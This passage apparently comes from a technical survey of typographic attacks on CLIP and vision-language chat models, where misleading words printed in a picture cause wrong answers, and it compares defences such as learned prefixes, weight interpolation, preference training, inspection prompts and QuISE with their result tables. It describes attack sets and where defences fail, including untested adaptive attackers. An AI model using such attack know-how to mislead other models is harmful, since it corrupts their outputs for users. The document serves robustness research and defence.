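3. Calculate a loss that measures how well the labels with the prefix resist the printed word and how much they have changed CLIP's answers on the clean photograph.
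4. Adjust the vector slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Let g be the embeddings of the ordinary labels and h those of the labels with the prefix. Write p(k | f, h) for the softmax probability of class k when CLIP compares a picture's embedding f with the labels h. If c is the correct class, the defence loss is

L_defence = −log p(c | f_attacked, h)

This is the usual loss for training a classifier, applied to the photograph with the misleading word. By itself it could turn the prefix into a general improvement for these 100 classes that distorts the meaning of other names. The identity loss discourages this by comparing the two sets of labels on the clean photograph:

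L_identity = Σ_k p(k | f_clean, g)·log [ p(k | f_clean, g) / p(k | f_clean, h) ]

It is zero when the prefix leaves every probability unchanged. If CLIP gives a photograph 90% for "dog" and 10% for "wolf" with ordinary labels, and the prefix changes this to 60% and 40%, the identity loss is about 0.23. The total is

L = L_defence + 3·L_identity

The prefix doesn't change the picture's embedding, so it can work only by changing the embeddings of the labels. Azuma and Matsui want a picture of a dog with a tag that reads "mouse" to resemble the label "a photo of a mouse" but not "a photo of a [DP] mouse", where [DP] is the learned prefix. The labels used by Cheng and colleagues give every option the same reading term, whereas a successful prefix makes that term small for every option.

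### Results with the prefix

The table shows accuracy in percent for ViT-B/32.

| Test pictures | Ordinary labels | Labels with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Ten collections without added words, average | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| The same collections with printed words, average | 34.6 | 44.2 |
| Photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues | 43.3 | 71.9 |
| PAINT photographs | 50.0 | 63.6 |
| RTA-100 photographs | 47.2 | 58.0 |

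Azuma and Matsui report an average gain of 17.7 points on the three sets of real photographs. This average gives the two small sets as much weight as RTA-100, which has 1,000 photographs. Counting every photograph equally reduces the gain to about 13 points. On the sets with printed words, the prefix recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost because of the words.

Compared with the "forget to spell" projection, the prefix did worse on the photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues, better on PAINT and about the same on RTA-100. Its main advantage is on clean pictures, where it lost less than one point of accuracy on average, whereas the projection lost 12. Accuracy with the prefix rose slightly on ImageNet but fell from 44.6% to 40.6% on a collection of textures. This may be because the prefix was trained in front of object names, while texture labels describe surfaces.

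Azuma and Matsui also tested variants of their method. Without the identity loss, average accuracy on clean pictures fell to 55.4%, so the method relies mainly on this loss to protect the class names. Placing the token at the end of the sentence reduced accuracy on the real photographs from 64.5% to 55.7%, and using three tokens instead of one reduced it to 48.1%. A prefix trained only with the identity loss, without any misleading words, scored 51.2% on these photographs, about four points above ordinary labels. Differences of a few points on these sets may therefore have little to do with resistance to misleading writing.

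The prefix suits systems that store image embeddings in advance, such as image search engines, because it changes only the labels. A new projection or a retrained encoder would require updating every stored embedding. Users can also leave the prefix out when they want CLIP to recognize text in images.

### Object detection

A prefix can work with a different image encoder if the text encoder stays the same. Azuma and Matsui tested this with RegionCLIP, a detector that adapts CLIP's image encoder to score regions of a picture. They trained a prefix with the original CLIP encoders and added it to RegionCLIP's labels without further training. The test pictures came from COCO and LVIS, two collections of everyday scenes, and had misleading words printed inside the box around each object.

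The scores below run from 0 to 100 and reflect both how many objects the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. In some tests, RegionCLIP received the true boxes and only had to name their contents. In the others, a separate network proposed the boxes.

| Collection and boxes | No added words, without → with prefix | Misleading words, without → with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, true boxes | 65.5 → 65.6 | 25.0 → 41.0 |
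| COCO, proposed boxes | 29.6 → 29.6 | 11.0 → 14.4 |
| LVIS, true boxes | 50.2 → 49.9 | 31.9 → 38.1 |
| LVIS, proposed boxes | 11.1 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 6.3 |

The prefix barely reduced performance on clean pictures. It transferred partially to COCO, where it recovered about 40% of the loss with ground-truth boxes but only 18% with proposed boxes, the more realistic condition.

### Later comparisons

Hufe and colleagues trained a new prefix for the larger OpenCLIP ViT-L and compared it with Dyslexify, their method, which switches off attention heads. The table shows accuracy in percent.

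| Test pictures | Unprotected | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 71.0 |
| Photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues | 50.6 | 82.8 | 60.6 |
| PAINT | 61.8 | 71.8 | 76.4 |
| ImageNet-100, no added words | 79.8 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| Food, no added words | 90.5 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| Aircraft, no added words | 36.4 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The prefix gained 32 points on the repetitive photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues but only 8 on the much more varied RTA-100. The smaller encoder showed the same pattern. Hufe and colleagues suspect that the prefix also learns features that help classify ImageNet-100, which would limit how well it generalises. The gain on clean ImageNet-100 pictures and the loss on aircraft fit this explanation.

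*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested the prefix for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on four newer kinds of attack. Two came from SCAM, the sticky-note collection, one with printed words and one with handwritten words. The third, SceneTAP, adds text planned to look natural in the scene. In the fourth, SELF, a vision-language model writes misleading text to suit the picture. The prefix raised accuracy by 13 to 20 points on all four, including from about 66% to 79% on the handwritten notes.

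They also separated the errors a defence corrects from those it causes. The recovery rate is the share of errors caused by the attack that the defence corrects. The harm rate is the share of correct answers on attacked pictures that the defence turns into errors. The prefix had a recovery rate of 39.3% and a harm rate of 3.2%. Dyslexify scored 57.9% and 1.9%, but on a different encoder, so these figures don't show which method is better.

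These studies all found that a single trained vector can help against words and lettering styles that weren't in its training data, but that many errors remain. In this form, the vector can't protect a chat model, because a chat model has no list of labels to attach it to.

### Telling a chat model to ignore the word

Teker and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B on conflicting colour words using two versions of the same task. The model scored 31.1% with a longer prompt that described a single English word in coloured ink, told the model to ignore the word and asked for the ink colour only. Its score was 60.0% with a shorter prompt that asked for the ink colour of the text and said nothing about ignoring the word.

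Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may have primed the model to attend to it. This is reasonable, but the prompts also differ in length, in how much they describe the picture and in whether they are phrased as a question or a command, and any of these differences could matter. The group's further test of nine wordings makes priming less convincing as the main cause. The table leaves out most of the requests for a one-word, lowercase answer.

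| Main part of the prompt | Ink colour given |
|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97% |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image" | 88% |
| "Return only the ink color shown in the image" | 83% |
| "What is the ink color of the text in the image?" | 58% |
| "state the ink color of the printed word" | 48% |
| "name the color of the ink, not the written word" | 45% |
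| "State the ink color of the letters" | 37% |
| "Read the image and give only the ink color" | 31% |
| "Ink color only" | 24% |

The prompt that warned the model about the written word did better than three that didn't mention it. Teker and colleagues conclude that the clearest and most specific prompts worked best, but this doesn't fit the results well either. "Ink color only" is as specific as any of them but scored lowest, and the highest-scoring prompt doesn't contain the word "ink". Two prompts that ask about "the letters" scored 97% and 37%. This order would be hard to predict without running the test.

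The percentages probably include the ten pictures in which word and ink agree, because no whole number of correct answers out of 90 gives 45%. If the model got all ten right, as it did in the main test, scores on the conflicting pictures alone would range from about 16% to 97%. The short question from the main test is also in this list, and on the same assumption its score would have fallen from 60% to about 53% with no change of wording.

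To test priming properly, researchers could take one prompt and add or remove only the instruction to ignore the word. A version with an equally long but irrelevant instruction would show whether length matters. They would also need to test several models, since these results come from only one. The experiment does show that Qwen2-VL-7B can name the ink color in nearly all of these pictures. Its failures with other prompts therefore come from how it used the visual information available to it.

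### Describing the picture before answering

A chat model can also describe the picture before it answers. If it describes the stingray as a flat grey fish, it can then use that text as well as the image, which may help offset the influence of the printed words "tape player".

Cheng and colleagues tested two more chat models with the prompts that had helped LLaVA-1.5, an instruction to focus on visual aspects and a request for a description first. In the two-stage version, they asked the model for a detailed description, then for details the description had missed, and then for the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent on pictures with misleading words.

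| Model | Original prompt | Focus on visual aspects | Describe in two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (13 billion parameters) | 54.0 | 56.8 | 81.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 60.9 | 61.6 | 74.6 |

Telling the model what to look at raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 12 points but the other two models' accuracy by less than 3. Having the model write a description helped all three much more. With the two-stage prompt, LLaVA-1.6 scored only 11.3 points below its accuracy without misleading words.

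Similarly, adding an instruction to be "unaffected by typographic texts" helped LLaVA-1.5 only when the model described the picture first. Accuracy with misleading words stayed at 57% when the model answered directly, but the instruction raised it from 69.3% to 77.3% with a simple description and from 74.0% to 78.1% with the two-stage one. Instructions to ignore text may help more when the model has already written a description it can rely on instead.

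The paper mainly reports the gap between accuracy with and without misleading words, which can make a prompt look better than it is. On colour questions, asking InstructBLIP for a description instead of a direct answer reduced the gap from 24.1 to 16.6 points. The gap shrank because accuracy on clean pictures fell from 86.2% to 76.9%, while accuracy with misleading words fell slightly, from 62.1% to 60.3%.

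### Looking for suspicious text first

These three models are old by 2026 standards. Lu and colleagues tested a different two-step prompt on four later ones. The first step asks the model to look for suspicious text or logos, and the second gives it the results along with the question. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after adding the inspection step.

| Model | Handwritten notes | SceneTAP | SELF | All attacks |
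|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 → 96.6 | 71.9 → 83.3 | 17.1 → 19.0 | 46.8 → 52.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 → 86.9 | 72.3 → 79.6 | 11.3 → 14.4 | 43.8 → 46.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 → 89.4 | 59.3 → 80.7 | 4.5 → 10.7 | 33.2 → 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 → 99.7 | 86.8 → 93.4 | 54.8 → 50.8 | 72.7 → 71.9 |

The extra step helped every model by 7 to 21 points on SceneTAP but did little against SELF, the attack that misled the models most. SELF also strongly affects the last column because more than half of all the attacked pictures come from it. The prompt corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors that the attacks caused.

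The inspection also caused new errors, which explains why a model that already resists the text can get worse. GPT-4.1-mini answered 72.7% of the attacked pictures correctly without the inspection. The two-step prompt made 7.0% of those answers wrong, a loss of about 5.1 points, and corrected enough other answers to gain 4.3 points, so accuracy fell by 0.8 points. InternVL3.5 had far more errors to correct, and only 2.3% of its correct answers became wrong, so its accuracy rose by 12 points.

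Inspection can help only if the model recognises the text as misleading. In the street-sign tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed most of the conflicts even when prompted to check for them. Misleading text that a model writes to suit a picture may be just as hard to recognise, but Lu and colleagues don't report how often the inspection step detected such text.

### Why a good wording may fail elsewhere

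Wording can help only when the model still has the visual evidence. CLIP probably had it for the stingray, but the chat models seem to have lost most of it for the shaded letters in the two-layer pictures.

A label affects CLIP's answer in a relatively simple way because it has a single embedding. Azuma and Matsui trained a vector that changes this embedding to improve the result. The vector is specific to one text encoder, so Hufe and colleagues had to train another for ViT-L. Even with the same encoder, the benefit varied with the words and objects in the test.

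For chat models, researchers find good wordings by trial, and the effect depends on how each model learned to follow instructions. The instruction that raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 12 points raised InstructBLIP's by less than one. If we test nine prompts on 100 nearly identical pictures and keep the best, some of its lead may come from quirks of those pictures. The 97% result for the question about "the letters" therefore needs checking on other fonts, backgrounds and models before anyone relies on it.

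A fair test would use one set of pictures to choose the wording and another to measure its effect. The second set should include clean pictures and objects with correct labels, so that a prompt can't score well by making the model reject every word it reads. Of the prompts tested here, asking for a description first has the most consistent results, but they come from three models released in 2023 and 2024.

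## Suppressing the effect by retraining the model or editing the picture

Prompts and learned prefixes leave the picture and the image encoder unchanged. Developers can also retrain the encoder so that lettering affects it less, or remove the lettering before the model processes the picture. Both approaches correct more errors than most prompts do, but they can take away text the user needs.

### Fine-tuning on pictures with misleading labels

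Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of new examples. To make CLIP resist misleading words, developers print a wrong class name on each training photograph and keep the correct class as the target. They usually freeze the text encoder, so the label embeddings stay the same and CLIP still accepts any label.

Training minimises the same defence loss as Defense-Prefix, but instead of a single vector it can adjust every weight in the image encoder, including those CLIP needs for other tasks. The loss measures only the new pictures, so it does not prevent the drop in accuracy elsewhere that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

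Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, measured forgetting on several ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning a ViT-B/32 on photographs of house numbers raised its accuracy on them from 31.5% to 97.2% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 47.2%. The larger ViT-L/14 lost only about 2.5 points on ImageNet after the same training.

If every word printed in the training pictures is misleading, a model can lower its loss by ignoring all writing, which would make it worse at reading. It can also learn to avoid whatever class the writing names, and would then misclassify a bowl with "bowl" written on it. Testing the model on photographs without text would not reveal either problem.

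### Mixing the old and new weights

To limit forgetting, Ilharco and colleagues average the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning. They call the method PAINT (Patching with Interpolation), and the set of 110 PAINT photographs used in earlier comparisons comes from the same work. If θ stands for all the weights of a model, the mixture is

θ_new = (1 − α)·θ_original + α·θ_fine-tuned

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The table shows accuracy in percent for the house-number example.

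| α | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 63.4 |
| 0.25 | 78.3 | 62.8 |
| 0.5 | 95.2 | 60.5 |
| 1 | 97.2 | 47.2 |

The halfway mixture keeps 97% of the gain on house numbers and avoids more than four fifths of the loss on ImageNet. To choose α, Ilharco and colleagues set aside pictures from the new task and from a task the model should still do well, usually ImageNet. They try values between 0 and 1 and keep the one with the highest average accuracy on the two tasks. Stopping the training early or using a smaller learning rate gives a similar trade-off, but every new setting requires another training run.

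Earlier researchers had found that networks which share part of their training can often be averaged without losing accuracy, even though a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. A fine-tuned model shares all of the original model's training, so there was reason to expect that averaging the two would work.

To counter typographic attacks, Ilharco and colleagues printed a random wrong class name on each photograph in SUN397, a collection covering 397 kinds of scene, in varying fonts, sizes, colours and positions. They fine-tuned CLIP on these altered photographs, then tested the mixture on their 110 photographs of objects with handwritten notes, such as an artichoke labelled "pineapple". None of the objects or written words were SUN397 classes.

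ViT-L/14's accuracy on these photographs rose by 41 points, or about 45 more pictures classified correctly, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. Training on printed scene names therefore helped with handwritten object names. Larger encoders followed the words more often before the patch but also benefited more from it. Ilharco and colleagues did not report how well the patched encoder could read, or whether it still recognised objects that carried correct labels.

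Azuma and Matsui tested PAINT with ViT-B/32 on the ten datasets they used for Defense-Prefix. Average accuracy on pictures with printed words rose from 34.6% to 49.9%, compared with 44.2% for Defense-Prefix. On the same datasets without added words, average accuracy fell from 61.6% to 59.6%, compared with 60.9% for Defense-Prefix. PAINT's largest loss was on satellite photographs, where accuracy dropped from 43.0% to 38.2%, a loss that testing on ImageNet alone would not have revealed.

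### Training CLIP to prefer the object

Developers often train chat models on pairs of answers, one better than the other. *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to CLIP. Each training example consists of a picture with a misleading word in it, the object's label as the preferred answer, and the word's label as the rejected one.

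Let s_o and s_w be the picture's similarity to the object's label and the word's label in the original model, and s′_o and s′_w the same similarities during training. With CLIP's scale factor a, one version of the method calculates

h = a·[(s′_o − s′_w) − (s_o − s_w)]

and minimises −log σ(βh), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The quantity h measures how much the object's lead over the word has grown since training began.

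In the invented apple example, the similarities with the "iPod" note were 0.24 for "apple" and 0.28 for "iPod". Suppose training changes them to 0.27 and 0.25. The lead of "apple" over "iPod" rises by 0.06, from −0.04 to 0.02, so with a scale factor of 100, h is 6. If β is 1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.002, and this picture has almost no further effect on the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning does not compare the model with the original in this way.

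This loss depends only on the difference between two labels' scores, so training can reduce it by lowering the score for "iPod" without raising the score for "apple" much, and a third label could then score highest. Partly for this reason, Afzali and colleagues added a second loss that penalises changes to CLIP's outputs on clean pictures, much like the identity loss of Defense-Prefix.

They trained on ImageNet-100 and tested on eight other datasets. The best version, KTO, marks single answers as desired or undesired instead of comparing pairs. It raised average accuracy on pictures with printed words from 31.3% to 51.7%, compared with 46.3% for PAINT. Without the satellite photographs, KTO's average lead over PAINT shrinks from 5.4 to 3.4 points. On clean pictures, KTO averaged about 57.1%, slightly better than PAINT's 56.7% but below the original model's 58.7%.

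Afzali and colleagues also trained a version with a single matrix W after the encoders, which lets the user choose between reading and object recognition. A standard decomposition writes W as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength that W gives to each of a set of directions. They replace it with

W_t = UΣᵗVᵀ

At t = 0 every strength is 1, which restores the original CLIP scores. At t = 1 the model uses the trained matrix. If training gave a direction associated with writing a strength of 0.9 (an invented figure), that direction's contribution to the score would be multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81, because the matrix acts on both the picture and the label. At t = 4 the factor would be about 0.43, and at t = −4 about 2.3. Higher values of t made the model favour objects, and negative values made it favour the written word. Gains in one came at the expense of the other, so t only lets the user choose a point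 on the trade-off.

### Training a model when to read

Newer methods try to avoid a fixed trade-off by making the model's use of text in the picture depend on the question. An encoder that follows instructions, such as the one in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, lets developers keep the model's ability to read. But the user has to give the right instruction, and the encoder can't reuse one stored embedding of a picture for every question.

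*Read or Ignore?*, which introduced RIO-Bench, proposes training chat models on pairs of questions about the same scene, where the model must read the text to answer one and ignore it to answer the other. A model that always ignores writing would get half of these questions wrong. The paper reports that its defence resists misleading words without losing the ability to understand text. But the training data also come from RIO-Bench, so comparing this defence with the methods above would require results on pictures from other sources.

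### Covering the text

Retraining requires access to the model's weights, which users of commercial models don't have, but they can edit the picture. A detector finds the text, and a program either covers it with a plain colour or uses inpainting to guess what was behind it. The model then answers from the edited copy. T-MARS hides text in the same way to select training pictures, but this method edits the picture each time someone asks a question.

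Lu and colleagues tested several edits on 600 pictures with misleading words. Two chat models averaged 57.1% accuracy with the words in place and 88.9% on the original pictures. Changing the words' appearance, for example with a different font, lower contrast or a mild blur, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Deleting the words, covering them or changing their meaning raised it to 86.6%. The changes in appearance left the words readable, so a stronger blur might still work.

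Removing text from a picture causes problems when the question is about that text. Suppose a user photographs a medicine bottle and asks what dose the label gives. If the program has removed the lettering, the picture no longer contains the answer. The model may report that no dose is visible or, worse, give a common one. The same edit would do no harm if the question were "Is this a bottle or a jar?", so a useful defence has to treat the two questions differently.

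### Replacing the text twice

QuISE (Query-Irrelevant Semantic Editing), the method that Lu and colleagues propose, checks whether the answer depends on the text. It works with any chat model that accepts pictures, in these steps:

1. The chat model answers the question from the unedited picture. The program keeps this answer in reserve.
2. The chat model lists the text it can read, and OCR software finds where each piece is.
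3. The chat model selects the text that could influence its answer. If it selects none, the program returns the reserve answer.
4. An inpainting program removes the selected text. The chat model checks candidate words from a fixed list of abstract terms and keeps those unrelated to both the question and the picture. The program chooses two for each piece of text.
5. The program makes two copies of the picture, each with different replacement words where the original text was.
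6. The chat model answers the question from both copies. If the two answers agree and neither is empty or a refusal, the program returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the reserve answer.

For a mug labelled "bowl", the copies might say "theory" and "harmony" instead. The model would probably answer "mug" both times, and that would replace its original answer, "bowl". For the medicine bottle, neither copy would show the dose, so the two answers should differ or be invalid. The program then returns the dose that the model read from the unedited picture. The check fails if the model guesses the same dose twice.

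Lu and colleagues chose unrelated words after comparing four kinds of replacement on 1,810 pictures. Words related to the question still affected the answers, especially if they were false (for example, the wrong colour name for a question about the colour of a cloth). Words unrelated to the question had little effect, whether or not they fitted the picture.

The method is slow. Lu and colleagues don't give the number of model calls, but their description implies at least five extra calls for every edited picture: one to list the text, one to select it, one or more to check the replacements and two for the new answers. If the chat model finds no text, the method needs only one extra call. The text detector, inpainting program and text renderer also take time.

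### How many errors QuISE corrects

The tests covered 8,558 pictures from SCAM, SceneTAP and SELF, the attack sets used to test the inspection prompt described earlier. An attack error is a picture that the model got right before the attack and wrong after it. As before, the recovery rate is the share of these errors that the defence corrects, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers on attacked pictures that the defence turns into wrong ones.

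| Model | Accuracy before → after QuISE | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% → 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% → 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% → 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% → 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

QuISE did far better than the inspection prompt, which had a recovery rate of 19% to 29%. The difference was greatest on SELF, where QuISE raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 17.1% to 63.7%, while the inspection prompt raised it only to 19.0%.

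With QuISE, InternVL3.5 still got 36.6% of the attacked pictures wrong. Based on the recovery rate and the gain in accuracy, at most about 13 percentage points of this were attack errors that QuISE failed to correct. Nearly all the other errors were on pictures that the model also got wrong without the misleading words, and a defence against text can't be expected to fix those.

To measure how much the defence impairs reading, Lu and colleagues used 500 questions from each of two collections, TextVQA and ST-VQA, which require the model to read real text in a picture. Retention is the average score with the defence as a percentage of the score without it. The table compares results for Qwen2.5-VL with different numbers of edited copies.

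| Rule | Accuracy on attacked pictures | Retention on reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.8% | 100% |
| One copy, always accept its answer | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Two copies must agree (QuISE) | 78.0% | 80.5% |
| Two of three copies must agree | 79.5% | 76.2% |
| All three copies must agree | 77.4% | 83.2% |

Requiring two copies to agree doubled retention and lowered accuracy on the attacked pictures by only 1.4 points. Deleting the selected text corrected slightly more errors than QuISE, but its retention was 37 to 42 points lower in the three open models. For Qwen2.5-VL, retention with deletion was about 40%, the same as with a single replacement. The new words therefore help preserve reading only by making it possible to compare two different copies. Deleting the text twice would produce the same picture.

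QuISE lowered Qwen2.5-VL's reading score by about a fifth, which is a serious problem if a user needs the model to read a dose correctly. On questions that didn't require reading, it caused no new errors in 9,006 answers about clean pictures of aircraft, food and other objects.

### Comparing the defences

Gains and losses in the table are in percentage points. "Eight collections" means the pictures with printed words that Afzali and colleagues used in their tests. "Three attack sets" means SCAM, SceneTAP and SELF.

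| Defence | Test pictures | Access needed | Training needed | Gain on conflicting pictures | Loss on clean pictures | Effect on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Forget to spell" projection | Eight collections | Embeddings | One matrix | 4.5 | 10.5 | Almost none left |
| Defense-Prefix | Eight collections | Text encoder | One vector | 9.3 | 0.8 | None if the user leaves out the prefix |
| PAINT | Eight collections | Model weights | Image encoder | 15.0 | 1.9 | Not reported |
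| Preference training (KTO) | Eight collections | Model weights | Image encoder | 20.4 | 1.6 | Not reported for this version |
| Dyslexify | RTA-100 | Attention heads | None | 13.4 | 0.5 | 12 to 31 points lower |
| Concept localisation | RTA-100 | Attention heads | None | 16.6 | 0.5 | Not reported |
| Inspection prompt | Three attack sets | Input and output | None | −0.8 to 11.9 | Not reported | Shown only in a chart |
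| Deletion of selected text | Three attack sets | Input and output | None | About 30 to 34 | Not reported | About 60% of the score lost |
| QuISE | Three attack sets | Input and output | None | 13.1 to 31.2 | 0 | About 20% of the score lost |

Gains are comparable only between rows with the same test pictures. The four rows for the eight collections start from the same CLIP results, although Afzali and colleagues took the figures for the three older methods from Azuma and Matsui instead of rerunning the methods. Dyslexify and concept localisation, the method by Liu and colleagues, were both tested on RTA-100 with the same five encoders, and their losses were measured on ImageNet-100. In the last three rows, the figures for deletion cover only the open models. QuISE gained between 29.5 and 31.2 points on those models, and its smallest gain was on GPT-4.1-mini, which had fewer errors to correct.

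None of the tests in the table used text chosen to defeat the defence being tested. The images in the eight collections have randomly chosen class names printed on them, and the photographs and attack sets in the other rows were not made with these defences in mind. The gains therefore apply to accidental conflicts and to attackers who don't know about the defence. An attacker who knows about it could succeed more often, but these tests don't measure by how much.
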